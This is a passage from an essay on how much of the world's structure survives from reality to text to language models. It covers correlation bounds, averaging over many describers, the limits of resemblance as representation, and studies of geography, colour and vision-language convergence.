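Suppose now that each link preserves distance only approximately. If the first link changes any distance by at most ε₁ and the second by at most ε₂, the two together change it by at most ε₁ + ε₂. The errors may partly cancel, but in the worst case they have the same sign and add up.

Even small errors can change which of two distances is longer. The six distances on the road form 15 pairs, and the closest pairs, such as 30 km and 40 km, differ by 10 km. Suppose each link changes a distance by at most 4 km, with the model's distances rescaled to kilometres. One link can then shrink the difference between two distances by at most 8 km, so all 15 pairs keep their order. Two links can shrink it by up to 16 km, and only 11 pairs are certain to keep their order. Three links, from road to belief to text to model, can shrink it by up to 24 km, so only the eight pairs that differ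 by more than 24 km are certain to keep their order.

This result generalizes to metric spaces, which are collections with a distance between every two members. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance between two such spaces is half the largest discrepancy in distance that remains when their members are matched as well as possible. It satisfies the triangle inequality, so the mismatch between world and model is never more than the mismatch between world and text plus the mismatch between text and model. But the best match need not pair the vector for "Arden" with Arden, so two spaces can be close by this measure even if the model has confused two towns.

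### What two correlations guarantee

Researchers rarely know the largest error at a link. They usually report a correlation, which carries over less well than people tend to expect. *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves what two correlations guarantee about a third.

Let r be the correlation between the distances in the world and those in the text, and s the correlation between the distances in the text and those in the model. The proof splits the world's distances into a part that follows the text and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it, and does the same for the model's distances. If h is the correlation between the two remainders, the correlation between world and model is

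rs + h√((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

Since h cannot be lower than −1, the correlation between world and model is at least rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)). If the remainders are uncorrelated, h is zero and the correlation is rs. The post also shows that rs is the average correlation for three lists drawn at random from all those with the given r and s.

The same bound can be explained geometrically. Each list of distances, after its average is subtracted, can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per pair of items. The correlation between two lists is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Cook (2019) points out in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* that angles obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between the first and third arrows is at most the sum of the other two angles. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Across two such links, the angle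 is at most about 52 degrees, so the correlation is at least 0.62. Across three, the angle is at most about 78 degrees and the correlation at least about 0.22.

| Correlation at each link | Lowest possible after two links | Product of two | Lowest possible after three links | Product of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
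| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 | −0.35 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | −0.73 | 0.34 |

Two equally strong links guarantee a positive correlation between the two ends of the chain only if each link's correlation is above about 0.71. With three links, each has to be above about 0.87. Many correlations that researchers would count as strong evidence of a match are below these thresholds, so a chain of them does not guarantee that its two ends are positively correlated.

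Langford, Schwertman and Owens found a failure of this kind in the batting records of the New York Yankees. Players who hit more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to have more home runs, but players who hit more triples did not tend to hit more home runs. This is probably because triples depend on running fast and home runs on hitting hard, while fast runners and hard hitters both get plenty of base hits.

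Resemblance could fail to carry over in the same way with joint mentions of cities. Two cities may often be mentioned together in print because they are close to each other or because both are famous. If the mentions match the map because of the nearby pairs, and a model's vectors match the mentions because of the famous pairs, the vectors might not match the map.

Still, the worst case is a poor guide to what usually happens. A commenter on the LessWrong post recommends looking at what causes the correlations, and notes that correlation often carries over when the middle variable lies on the causal path between the other two. Text lies on the path from the world to a text-trained model, which is a reason to expect an overall correlation closer to the product of the two links' correlations than to the lower limit. But any one measurement of the text, such as a count of joint mentions, covers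 only a small part of what the model learns from.

The end-to-end correlation can be higher than the product of the correlations at each link. In the post's example, each of two links has a correlation of 0.5, but the outer variables correlate at 0.4 instead of the expected 0.25, which would be some evidence of another connection between them. For a text-trained model, such a result would suggest that the model learned about distances from text that the researcher didn't count, such as sentences that state distances.

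The calculation also assumes that all the correlations cover the same items. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains that measures of representational similarity compare two networks on one fixed set of inputs. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, work out how high two correlations must be to guarantee a third of a given size, and consider what this implies for variables investigated in different studies. If one study compares text with the world for 50 cities and another compares a model with text for colours, the product of their results describes neither cities nor colours. Even with the same cities, both studies have to use the same measure of distance in the text, or the problem of the football rivals returns.

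### Why a model can do better than its sources

Even if each link loses some of the pattern, a model may resemble the world more closely than some of its describers' beliefs do, because it learns from many describers and their mistakes can cancel out.

Suppose each describer's estimates of the distances between towns correlate at r with the true distances, and their errors are independent. The average of n describers' estimates then has a correlation with the truth of

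r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/n)

As n grows, the errors in the average shrink, while the true pattern, which all the describers share, does not. With r = 0.5 and ten describers, the average correlates with the true distances at 0.5/√0.325, or about 0.88. If a model's distances then correlate at 0.9 with this average, the bound guarantees a correlation of at least 0.58 with the true distances, and the product of the two correlations is 0.79. Even at 0.58, the model would match the true distances better than any one of the ten describers.

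The result depends heavily on whether the describers' errors are independent. Travellers who walk from Arden to Dorn are all tired by the last stretch, so they may all overestimate it, and averaging their reports does not remove that error. The table compares independent errors with errors that are half shared, meaning that half the variance of each describer's error is common to everyone.

| Number of describers | Correlation with the truth, independent errors | Correlation with the truth, half-shared errors |
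| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.63 |

When describers share the same errors, adding text from more than the first ten makes almost no difference. The mistaken belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia is presumably common for reasons that many people share, such as Sydney's size and fame, so no amount of averaging would remove it. Copying has a similar effect, because a hundred websites that repeat one encyclopedia's mistake count as one describer.

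Training rewards a model for predicting each writer, mistakes included, so it does not literally average their estimates. But a model that cannot memorise everything gains more from learning a pattern that many writers share than from learning one writer's private mistake, because the shared pattern helps to predict all of those writers. This makes an effect like averaging plausible, though the formula does not show how large it would be in a real model.

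A model can also combine what different people know, and so represent a whole layout that none of them knows. Suppose one writer describes the 10 km from Arden to Bray and the 20 km from Bray to Colne, and another describes the 40 km from Colne to Dorn. If both say the road is straight, their descriptions together imply that Arden is 70 km from Dorn, even if neither writer knows it.

### The limit on information

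However well a model combines its sources, it cannot contain more information about the world than reaches it. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes this exact. Let W be the state of the world, T the whole training text and M the trained model. The mutual information I(W; M) measures how much knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the world. If the world affects the model only through the text, then

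I(W; M) ≤ I(W; T)

Williams's colour example relied on the same condition. The two sides are equal only if the model keeps everything in the text that bears on the world. If every writer leaves out Bray because readers know where it is, and nothing else in the text gives any clue to its position, no training method can recover it.

The limit applies to the training text as a whole, so a model can still do better than any one describer. It also applies only to information that comes through the text. People choose a model's design and which texts to include, and raters later judge its answers. If these choices and judgments depend on facts about the world, they can also bring information into the model.

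Despite this limit on information, a model can resemble the world more closely than the text it was trained on does. Someone can draw an accurate map of a road from a page of sentences about distances. The map contains no more information than the sentences, but the arrangement of its points resembles the road much better than the arrangement of the words does. In the newspaper example, a model that relied on the printed distances could match the road perfectly even though joint mentions have almost no correlation with it. So a model may match the world well even when one statistic of its training text matches it poorly.

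### Copies of portraits and maps of maps

Even a perfect match between a model's structure and the road's would not by itself show that the model represents the road, because resemblance and representation have different logical properties. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point about pictures in *Languages of Art* (1968). Resemblance is symmetric, so a woman resembles her portrait as much as it resembles her, but she does not represent the portrait. Resemblance is also reflexive, since everything resembles itself, but few things represent themselves.

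The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) extends the argument to isomorphism, which is also symmetric and reflexive. Some philosophers have replaced isomorphism with a one-way mapping, such as a homomorphism. This removes the symmetry, but everything still maps onto itself. The entry also objects that mathematicians studied non-Euclidean geometries long before Einstein used them to describe spacetime. If isomorphism were enough for representation, Bernhard Riemann's geometry would already have represented spacetime, and he would have discovered general relativity.

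Goodman himself held that a picture represents something by denoting it, as a name does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005), he was interested in the routes that reference can take, including indirect ones, and did not try to explain how particular marks came to denote particular things. For example, a picture of a bald eagle can refer indirectly to the United States because it denotes a bird that exemplifies a label like "bold and free", which also applies to the country. Each step in this example depends on customs for using pictures and words.

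Isomorphism has a third property, transitivity, and the transitivity argument would be stronger if representation had it too. Philosophy Bear's claim about models of models relies on representation being transitive. But naming is a clear counterexample. With quotation marks, "Warsaw" names a word, and that word names a city, but the quoted form does not name the city. This is why "Warsaw" has six letters, but it is false, or nonsense, to say that the city does.

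With pictures, representation carries over less consistently from one link to the next. Suárez (2003) argues in *Scientific Representation* that similarity and isomorphism are common means of representation but do not constitute it. His example is Francis Bacon's variation on Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent X, which he thinks represents the earlier painting but not the pope. However, if an embassy hangs a careful copy of a queen's portrait, visitors reasonably take it to be a picture of the queen.

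Suppose a cartographer who has never been to Lisbon draws a new street map of the city from an old one. The old map leaves out a street, so the new one does too, and it is therefore wrong about Lisbon. If a historian prints a facsimile of the old map in a book about cartography, the missing street is not a mistake in the facsimile, and adding it would be one. The new map and the facsimile could be identical, and so resemble Lisbon equally well and the old map equally well, but the new map represents the city and the facsimile represents the old map.

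Someone who wants to explain representation mainly by resemblance might add a causal condition to give representation a direction. Lisbon influenced the old map, which influenced the new sheets, and no influence ran the other way. This rules out the city representing the map. But it doesn't distinguish the street map from the facsimile, because both inherited their pattern from Lisbon through the same old map. They differ in what people made them for and in what counts as a mistake in each.

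A pretrained model is in some ways like the facsimile, because training rewards it for reproducing what writers put down, including their omissions. Someone who asks it for directions is using it as a street map. The model's correlation with the road helps predict whether that person will arrive, but the correlation is the same whether we treat the model as a facsimile or as a street map, so we can't use it to choose between the two.

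## What survives between the world, the text and the model: the measurements

We have to measure how much of the world's structure reaches a text-trained model, because we can't work it out from the limits on what correlations can guarantee. Some studies measure a single link, such as the match between a map and newspaper text, while others compare the world directly with a model.

### Cities in newspapers

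In *Language encodes geographical information*, Louwerse and Zwaan measured the link from world to text by itself. They took 50 large American cities and a sample of three to five million words from each of three newspapers of the mid-1990s. Many pairs of cities never shared a paragraph in samples of this size, so Louwerse and Zwaan used latent semantic analysis, an early method of making word vectors that gives two names similar vectors if they occur among similar words. They scaled the similarities into a map and correlated it with the cities' real longitude and latitude.

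They also made a map from a trillion words of web text by counting how often two cities' names appeared within a few words of each other. Finally, they asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the cities on a sheet with no borders or states.

| Source of the map | Correlation with longitude | Correlation with latitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 |
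| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Web text | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Students, averaged | 0.81 | 0.83 |

With 50 cities, a correlation of 0.28 or more, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in 20. The *New York Times* result for longitude is therefore barely distinguishable from chance, but the results taken together are clearly distinguishable from it. They show that newspaper text preserves a rough layout of the country, and that the students knew that layout much better.

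The text also distorted the layout. The *Los Angeles Times* was less accurate than the other two papers about cities in the West and more accurate about distant regions. A newspaper presumably mentions nearby cities for many reasons besides their location, as with the football rivals Arden and Dorn. The similarities also do not determine the map's orientation, so the researchers had to supply it. Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, point out that text-derived maps of this kind could not distinguish latitude from longitude, or the real map from one with north and south reversed.

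Louwerse and Zwaan also found that newspapers mention larger cities more often. The correlation between mentions and population was about 0.85 for the two New York papers and 0.61 for the *Los Angeles Times*. But the *New York Times* mentioned Boston almost twice as often as Chicago, which had nearly five times as many people. The students' average guess for Boston was 1.7 million, about three times its real population. Across all the cities, their guesses correlated at 0.67 to 0.69 with newspaper mentions and at only 0.51 with actual populations. The students may have judged a city's size partly by how often they had heard of it, so the describers' beliefs may share some of the distortion in text.

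*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) helps explain why text preserves geography. It reports that how often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and that the same holds for words for times. It proves that in simple word-vector models, this regularity shapes the vectors so that a simple program can read off the coordinates. The arrangement persists even when the word counts are considerably disturbed, and it also appears in larger models. If this is right, information about distance is spread across many sentences about other things, so a model does not need many sentences that state distances.

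### What writers leave out

Word counts are less reliable for things that everyone knows. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described this problem as reporting bias, pointing out that murder is mentioned in text more often than breathing, although people breathe all the time and very few commit murder. People write to tell readers something new, so they leave out what readers can take for granted. For example, a recipe may specify green bananas but will rarely mention that ripe ones are yellow.

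Cory Paik and colleagues measured the effect on models in *The World of an Octopus* (2021). They asked people to judge the colours of 521 common objects, then compared those judgments with the colours associated with the objects in text and the colours predicted by language models. The models' predictions matched the text better than they matched people's judgments, and the text was often wrong. Models also trained on images did better.

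This is good evidence that information lost between the world and the text can also be missing from the model. However, the models were small by present standards, and today's chatbots can correctly state the colour of bananas. Even when few people state a fact, it may be possible to infer it from what they do say. People who have to learn about the visible world from others face the same problem.

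### Learning about appearance without sight

In 1992, Roger Shepard returned to second-order isomorphism with Lynn Cooper in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*. They asked people to judge how similar pairs of colours were, in some conditions from the colours themselves and in others from their names alone. For people with normal vision, scaling the judgments produced the familiar colour circle, which runs from red through yellow, green and blue to violet and back to red. The circle was much the same whether they had judged from the names or the colours.

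People with red-green colour blindness saw reds and greens as similar, so the circle collapsed when they judged the colours by sight, but it was close to normal when they judged from the names. Totally blind participants, who had only the names, also produced an arrangement that resembled the circle, though less closely.

The colour-blind participants are the most informative, because the same people gave both sets of judgments. They could not have seen the full colour circle, so they must have learned much of it from how other people talk about colour. This shows that language can convey relations among colours the learner has never seen. But the colour-blind participants still saw some colours, and the blind participants, like Lyre's Papageno, could ask what words meant.

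Language conveys some aspects of appearance better than others. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people. The participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed on everything except colour, even though sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words.

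Kim and colleagues concluded that the blind participants inferred an animal's appearance from what they knew about its kind and habitat. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that it is pink. If the participants had mainly remembered descriptions such as "elephants are grey", colour should have been one of the things they knew best.

Reporting bias may therefore distort features that can be inferred from other facts less than it distorts arbitrary ones. A language model could make similar inferences, since text contains plenty of information about which animals are birds. But the comparison with blind people is limited, because they have touched feathers and fur, and perhaps handled a toy elephant.

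### Colour, emotion and movement in models

The best-known comparison of language models with human colour perception is a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues. As Williams describes it, they gave three text-trained models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, prompts containing colour terms. They compared the resulting vectors with positions in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which distances are meant to match how different colours look to people. Using two methods of comparison, they found modest but statistically significant matches. Warm colours matched better than cool ones, and part of the variation depended on how writers use the terms.

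CIELAB is based on human vision, so even a perfect match would have shown agreement with colours as people see them, not with the physical properties of light. The models tested are also several generations old. A newer study covers many more features of experience, but it compares models with human ratings rather than with the world.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), Qihui Xu and colleagues had language models rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated on the same scales. Some scales measured features with no direct link to the senses or the body, such as how pleasant the thing named is. Others measured how strongly people experience that thing through each sense, or through actions with body parts such as the hand or foot.

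The models matched people most closely on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, less closely on sensory features, and least on motor features. Models that were also trained on images matched people more closely on features related to vision.

This fits the idea that text loses some kinds of structure more than others. People write at length about whether something is pleasant, but few describe which muscles they use to pick up a cup. The result for models trained on images also suggests that part of the loss comes from the training data, though such models may differ in other ways. The ratings are only indirect evidence about a model's internal structure, because a model could contain information about movement without using it to rate a word.

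### Places and dates

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark published the most widely cited evidence that language models contain something like a map and a timeline. They gave models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families the names of nearly 40,000 places and recorded the models' internal activity at the last token of each name. From this activity, they trained a linear probe, which predicts a quantity as a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, to predict latitude and longitude. Other probes predicted dates, including when about 37,500 historical figures died. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) describes this method and tests what it establishes.

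The probes are scored by R², the share of the variation in the true values that their predictions account for. A probe that always guessed the average would score about 0, and a perfect one would score 1. On places left out of their training, the probes of the Llama-2 models scored between 0.88 and 0.91. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models learn "the basic ingredients of a world model".

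Barenholtz tested how much of this a simpler system could achieve. He replaced the models' activity with static word vectors, which reflect the words that tend to appear near a given word and stay the same in every context. For names of several words, he averaged the vectors. Probes on these vectors scored 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death.

Some of the remaining gap exists because static vectors do not distinguish places with the same name. Paris in Texas shares a vector with Paris in France. Barenholtz therefore also tried static vectors with a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. These matched one of the Pythia models on coordinates and the smallest Llama-2 model on years of death, although no network had processed the names in context.

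He also found that the language models' advantage was mostly in assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Within a country or century, every system ordered the items poorly. A probe might therefore put Arden and Dorn in the right country but get the order of the towns along the road wrong.

These results suggest that much of the match with geography already exists in the text and that the network's own processing adds less than it seemed to. They do not show that the match is an illusion, because a static vector that predicts a town's coordinates also corresponds to geography to some extent. The structure mainly sorts places into countries, so "map" somewhat overstates it.

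In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) recovered meaningful chronological and spatial structure from simple projections of a model's output vectors, with no probe and no further training. This addresses another possible objection, that a probe trained on true coordinates might itself supply some of the structure. The structure does not depend on training a probe, although researchers still have to know which direction to project the vectors onto.

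### Concepts and photographs

Places and dates have natural measures of distance, but most concepts do not. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) compared models with Wikidata, a large volunteer-maintained database that stores facts as links between entries. Other programs had already turned these links into vectors, placing linked entries close together. The researchers took 20,000 common English words, used 16,000 to fit a rotation like the one in the brain-scan study, and tested it on the other 4,000.

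For the best model, the right entry was among the nearest 50 for more than 60% of the test words, compared with 1.25% by chance. Within each family, larger models usually did better. Results were worse for words with several meanings than for words with one, and worse for personal names than for common words, perhaps because many people share the same first name.

This is strong evidence that models organise concepts roughly as Wikidata does. But Wikidata is itself a human description, as the researchers acknowledge when they say it represents collective knowledge. The result is therefore fully consistent with the view that models represent only descriptions.

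Photographs are a better test because light from the objects produces them. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2024), Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues compared 14 language models with 14 vision models. For each concept, such as a kind of animal or vehicle, they averaged a vision model's vectors over many photographs of it and a language model's vectors over many Wikipedia sentences mentioning it. They used 70% of the concepts to find a rotation from the picture vectors to the word vectors, then applied it to the picture vectors of the other concepts and listed the nearest words.

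The language models' space contained 79,059 words, so the test was demanding. The researchers also checked whether the mapping could succeed using only word length and frequency.

| Test | Right word among the nearest 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Best pair of models | 64% |
| Random choice | 0.15% |
| Words represented only by length and frequency | 0.6% |
| One language model mapped to a shuffled copy of itself | 0.1% |

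The best pair of models ranked the right word first for about one concept in 20. The nearest ten words usually included grammatical forms and synonyms, while the nearest 100 corresponded roughly to a broad class. So the models shared categories more reliably than fine distinctions.

The match also varied by word. For the best pair, the figure was 57% for words with one meaning and 25% for words with four or more. The match was much better for rare words than for the most common ones, probably in part because common words tend to have more meanings. Mapping worked to some degree with as few as 297 known pairs, but every method Li and colleagues tried without known pairs failed.

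They argue that the two kinds of model have only the world in common, so any similarity between them must come from the world. This is not quite right, because people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, and the photographs came from a collection that people had sorted under English words. The best vision models had also been trained to assign pictures to categories that people had defined. Another kind of vision model, trained only to fill in missing parts of pictures, still placed the right word among the nearest 100 for about 55% of concepts. This result is harder to attribute to human categories, although the researchers still used those categories when they averaged the pictures.

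### Whether models converge on one picture of the world

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even if one learns from text and another from images. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality. They argue that models converge because the same world produces both text and images, and each model is learning a statistical picture of that world.

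If they are right, models trained on photographs would also agree with text models, so learning from human writing cannot be the only reason text models agree with each other.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huh and colleagues measured the similarity between vision and language models. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar pictures and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own. The score is the share of items on both lists, averaged over all the pictures. If three of the ten captions belong to pictures on the vision model's list, that picture scores 0.3.

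Chance would give a score of about 0.01. In a rerun by Koepke and colleagues, one typical pair of models scored 0.135, which is well above chance but means the two lists share little more than one item in ten. The main evidence for convergence was that the score rose with the language model's ability.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two features of modern models can produce a rise in measured similarity without any convergence. The first is the number of entries in each vector. Long lists of random numbers are almost at right angles to each other, so in a table of their similarities, each item resembles itself and hardly anything else. Two such tables look alike even if they are unrelated. For measures that compare whole tables of similarities, the score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the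 number of entries in each vector and n is the number of items. In the data they re-examined, d/n went as high as 8.

The second is the number of layers. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model should match which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the best score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 scores, and the best of 768 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 50. Larger models tend to have both longer vectors and more layers.

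To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture and repeated the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They set a threshold τ that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

where s is the original score and 1 is a perfect match. Anything below the threshold counts as zero. If the original score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.34, for example, the corrected score is only 0.09.

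They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on shared neighbours, because chance affects that measure much less. They concluded that models' representations increasingly match in which items are near each other, but not in the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations among things.

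Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the agreement about neighbours extends to fine detail. With only 1,024 pictures, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, and a vision model and a language model may pick the same ones because there are no closer matches. With millions of pictures, the vision model might match a photograph of a car with other cars seen from the same angle, while the language model matches its caption with captions about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the typical pair's score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data did not show this drop.

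The score stayed stable when the researchers lengthened the lists in proportion to the collection, to 1% of all items. Koepke and colleagues take this to mean that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. They also found that the gains from better language models level off for recent ones, and that richer captions do not close the gap.

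Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies reach conflicting results partly because they test for different degrees of similarity. Two models can give every item the same neighbours but at different distances, a difference like that between Edelman's degrees of faithfulness. The claim by Huh and colleagues would require all distances to match, but their main evidence concerned neighbours.

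Shi and colleagues also question the correction, showing that its threshold can rise with model size when researchers take the best score over all layers. The correction can then remove a real trend along with a spurious one. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 with model size into one of −0.85. The trend kept its direction when they compared only middle layers or only last layers. They therefore consider it an open question whether models are converging on the same distances. They attribute at least part of the drop in large collections to using a fixed number of neighbours, which tests finer distinctions as the collection grows.

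There is strong evidence that models trained on text and models trained on images share broad categories, but only weak evidence that they share much fine structure. Shi and colleagues published their analysis only in October 2026, so others have had little time to test it. A match in broad categories helps tell cars from birds, but it does not determine which car or bird a state is about.

### Different features with the same pattern

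Even after correction for chance, similarity analysis can produce a misleading match when two systems respond to different features that happen to vary together.

Suppose the road from Arden to Dorn climbs all the way. Arden is 50 m above sea level, Bray 120 m, Colne 300 m and Dorn 650 m. One system records only how far along the road each town is, and another records only its height. The six differences in height between pairs of towns are in the same order as the six road distances, so representational similarity analysis with ranks gives a perfect correlation of 1. Yet neither system contains any information about what the other records.

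Suppose the road continues for 35 km beyond Dorn and drops to a fifth town, Esk, at 60 m. Esk is the farthest town from Arden but has almost the same height. Over the ten pairs of towns, the correlation is now −0.20, though neither system has changed how it records anything. The first four towns were a poor test because height and distance rose together.

With a longer list of towns that climbed steadily, shuffling the towns' labels would not have revealed the problem. The match between height and distance is real, and shuffling only shows how often a match would arise if the two were unrelated. Adding towns would help only if some of them lay off the slope.

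The studies of places have this weakness. Barenholtz points out that places in the same region tend to share vocabulary about language, culture and weather. A model that arranged cities only by climate would match a map fairly well, because cities far from the equator are usually colder. Quito would be a useful test, since it is almost on the equator but cool because of its altitude. Williams's example of colour words is a similar case.

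Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this with a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised for theories that explain content by causes. If a horse seen in poor light produces the same mental state as a dog, the theory has to explain why that state wrongly represents the horse as a dog, rather than correctly representing it as "either a dog or a horse in poor light". They argue that measures of similarity between models cannot settle such questions, so convergence is not enough to show what the models represent.

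Landau and Keren also treat the chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues found as a practical example of this problem. But chance similarity shrinks as researchers add items, whereas two features that really vary together can keep matching however many items they add. To separate such features, researchers need items in which one varies without the other, or experiments that intervene on one of them inside the model.

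The table summarises the evidence by domain, including the studies of people who learned about appearance without sight.

| Domain | What is kept | What is distorted or lost | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locations of places | Rough layout, and especially the right country | Orientation of the map, and order within a country | Strong for the rough layout, though word associations explain much of it |
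| Dates | The right century | Order within a century | Strong for centuries |
| Sizes of cities | A rough ranking | Sizes of cities that newspapers favour | Moderate, from three newspapers |
| Relations among colours | Much of the colour circle | Some detail, especially among cool colours | Moderate, from older models and small studies of people |
| Colours of objects and animals | Some typical colours | Colours too obvious to mention or hard to infer | Moderate, from older models and a small study of blind people |
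| Shape, size and texture of animals | Much of what follows from an animal's kind | Some detail | Moderate, but from blind people and not from models |
| Emotional and other non-sensory features | Most of the pattern in human ratings | Relatively little | Strong for ratings, but not a comparison with the world |
| Sensory and motor features | Part of the sensory pattern | Much of the motor pattern | Strong for ratings, weaker for internal structure |
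| Everyday concepts, compared with a database | Which concepts are close to each other | Ambiguous words and personal names | Strong, but the database is also a human description |
| Everyday objects, compared with photographs | Broad categories | Differences within a category | Strong for categories, disputed for anything finer |

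## Whether inherited structure and chains of reference can complete each other

The structure that text preserves is good enough to distinguish cars from birds, but often too coarse to distinguish one car from another. A name like "Quito", however, picks out a single city even for a speaker who knows almost nothing about it. So structure and chains of use might complete each other. Chains of use could connect a model's words to things, while structure could supply knowledge of how those things are related.

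### What a chain gives a bad model

Søgaard accepts that chains of use contribute to reference but denies that they are enough, because a bad model can have the same chain as a good one. His examples include a model that has only memorised its training text and one that has learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop. Training can also fail for technical reasons unrelated to the text's origin, such as badly chosen settings. If a connection to the writers were enough for understanding, all these models would understand language.

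He also imagines two models that complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one by associating "door" with "slams" and the other by associating it with "Benny". If their training text contains no other sentence about slamming doors, the two models have the same history, but the first seems to understand the sentence better.

These examples count against a theory of understanding more than against a theory of reference. The memorising model chooses each word by looking up the previous thousand, so it copies its training text, and Lederman and Mahowald think its words refer just as the words on a photocopy do. They also distinguish what a word refers to from what a speaker refers to, and their account of derivative meaning concerns only words. So they can say that "door" refers to doors in the output of both of Søgaard's models. But then we learn almost nothing about a model from the chain of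 reference, because on this account "door" refers to doors whether the model could explain how a latch works or merely expects doors near Benny.

Søgaard's other objection is that the finished model depends partly on chance. Training starts from random numbers and improves them in small steps, so it settles on a solution near its starting point, which may not be the best one. Neither the writers nor the developers chose that starting point in any detail. He concludes that external causes cannot completely explain the model.

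He considers two replies. A chain theorist could count the random number generator as part of the chain, though it is unclear what that would explain. Or the theorist could point out that models with different starting points often develop similar internal structure, but this defends chains by appealing to structure. It seems simpler and better to reply that the starting point affects what a model learns about Paris, while the chain only has to explain why the word "Paris" refers to Paris. For example, two children with very different brains can learn the same name.

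Søgaard's own position combines internal and external causes. He suggests that structure more naturally fixes some concepts, such as colours, while chains of reference more naturally fix others, such as those expressed by proper names. This fits the comparison of models with Wikidata, where the match was worse for personal names than for common words. But some words don't fit the division neatly. An evenly spaced colour circle looks the same after a turn or a flip, so its structure cannot determine which vector stands for red, and people also learn the word "red" from each other. Words for substances don't clearly belong to either group.

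### Two worlds with the same text

Putnam's Twin Earth shows what each position implies about such a word. Suppose engineers on each planet train a model on texts written before anyone knew chemistry. The texts are identical on both planets, and so are the models' design and random starting point. The two models then have exactly the same weights, although "water" refers to H2O on one planet and XYZ on the other.

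| Position | What it implies about "water" in the two models |
| --- | --- |
| Shared structure is enough for reference | Their states have the same content, which covers any liquid that fits the pattern |
| Models know relations but not the things related | Both know the same relations, and neither knows which liquid has them |
| Models represent human descriptions | Both represent the same patterns of word use |
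| Structure counts only when the system uses it | After pretraining alone, their states probably concern only text; after feedback that rewards truth, one model's could be about H2O and the other's about XYZ |
| Reference comes through chains of writers | The word refers to H2O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's |

Which world is the model's own depends on where the model came from, which is a fact about its history and not its structure. So someone who thinks structure is enough can't avoid the first result by saying that each state refers to its best match in the model's own world.

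The view that models represent human descriptions has a smaller version of the same problem. If a model represents Earth's writings in particular, and not any writings with the same pattern, then here too history must determine which writings it represents.

The conclusion about models trained with feedback assumes that raters on both planets give the same marks to the same answers, so the models' weights remain identical. Raters on Earth approve of an answer because of how H2O behaves, while raters on Twin Earth approve of it because of how XYZ behaves. The two models' states can therefore have different contents under a theory that bases a state's content on why training kept it.

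Søgaard finds it absurd that identical models could differ in this way. In one of his examples, one company trains a copy of a model not to be sexist, another trains a second copy to be socialist, and the results happen to be identical. He asks whether the same output from each would mean something different. But his combined position has a similar consequence, because if external causes help fix what some words refer to, two identical models with different external causes can differ in what those words refer to. This doesn't seem absurd in Putnam's example, where two people who are alike in every internal respect refer to different liquids. It would be much stranger if the companies' intentions changed the meaning of every sentence, but a chain theorist doesn't have to say that they do, since both copies learned their words from the same writers.

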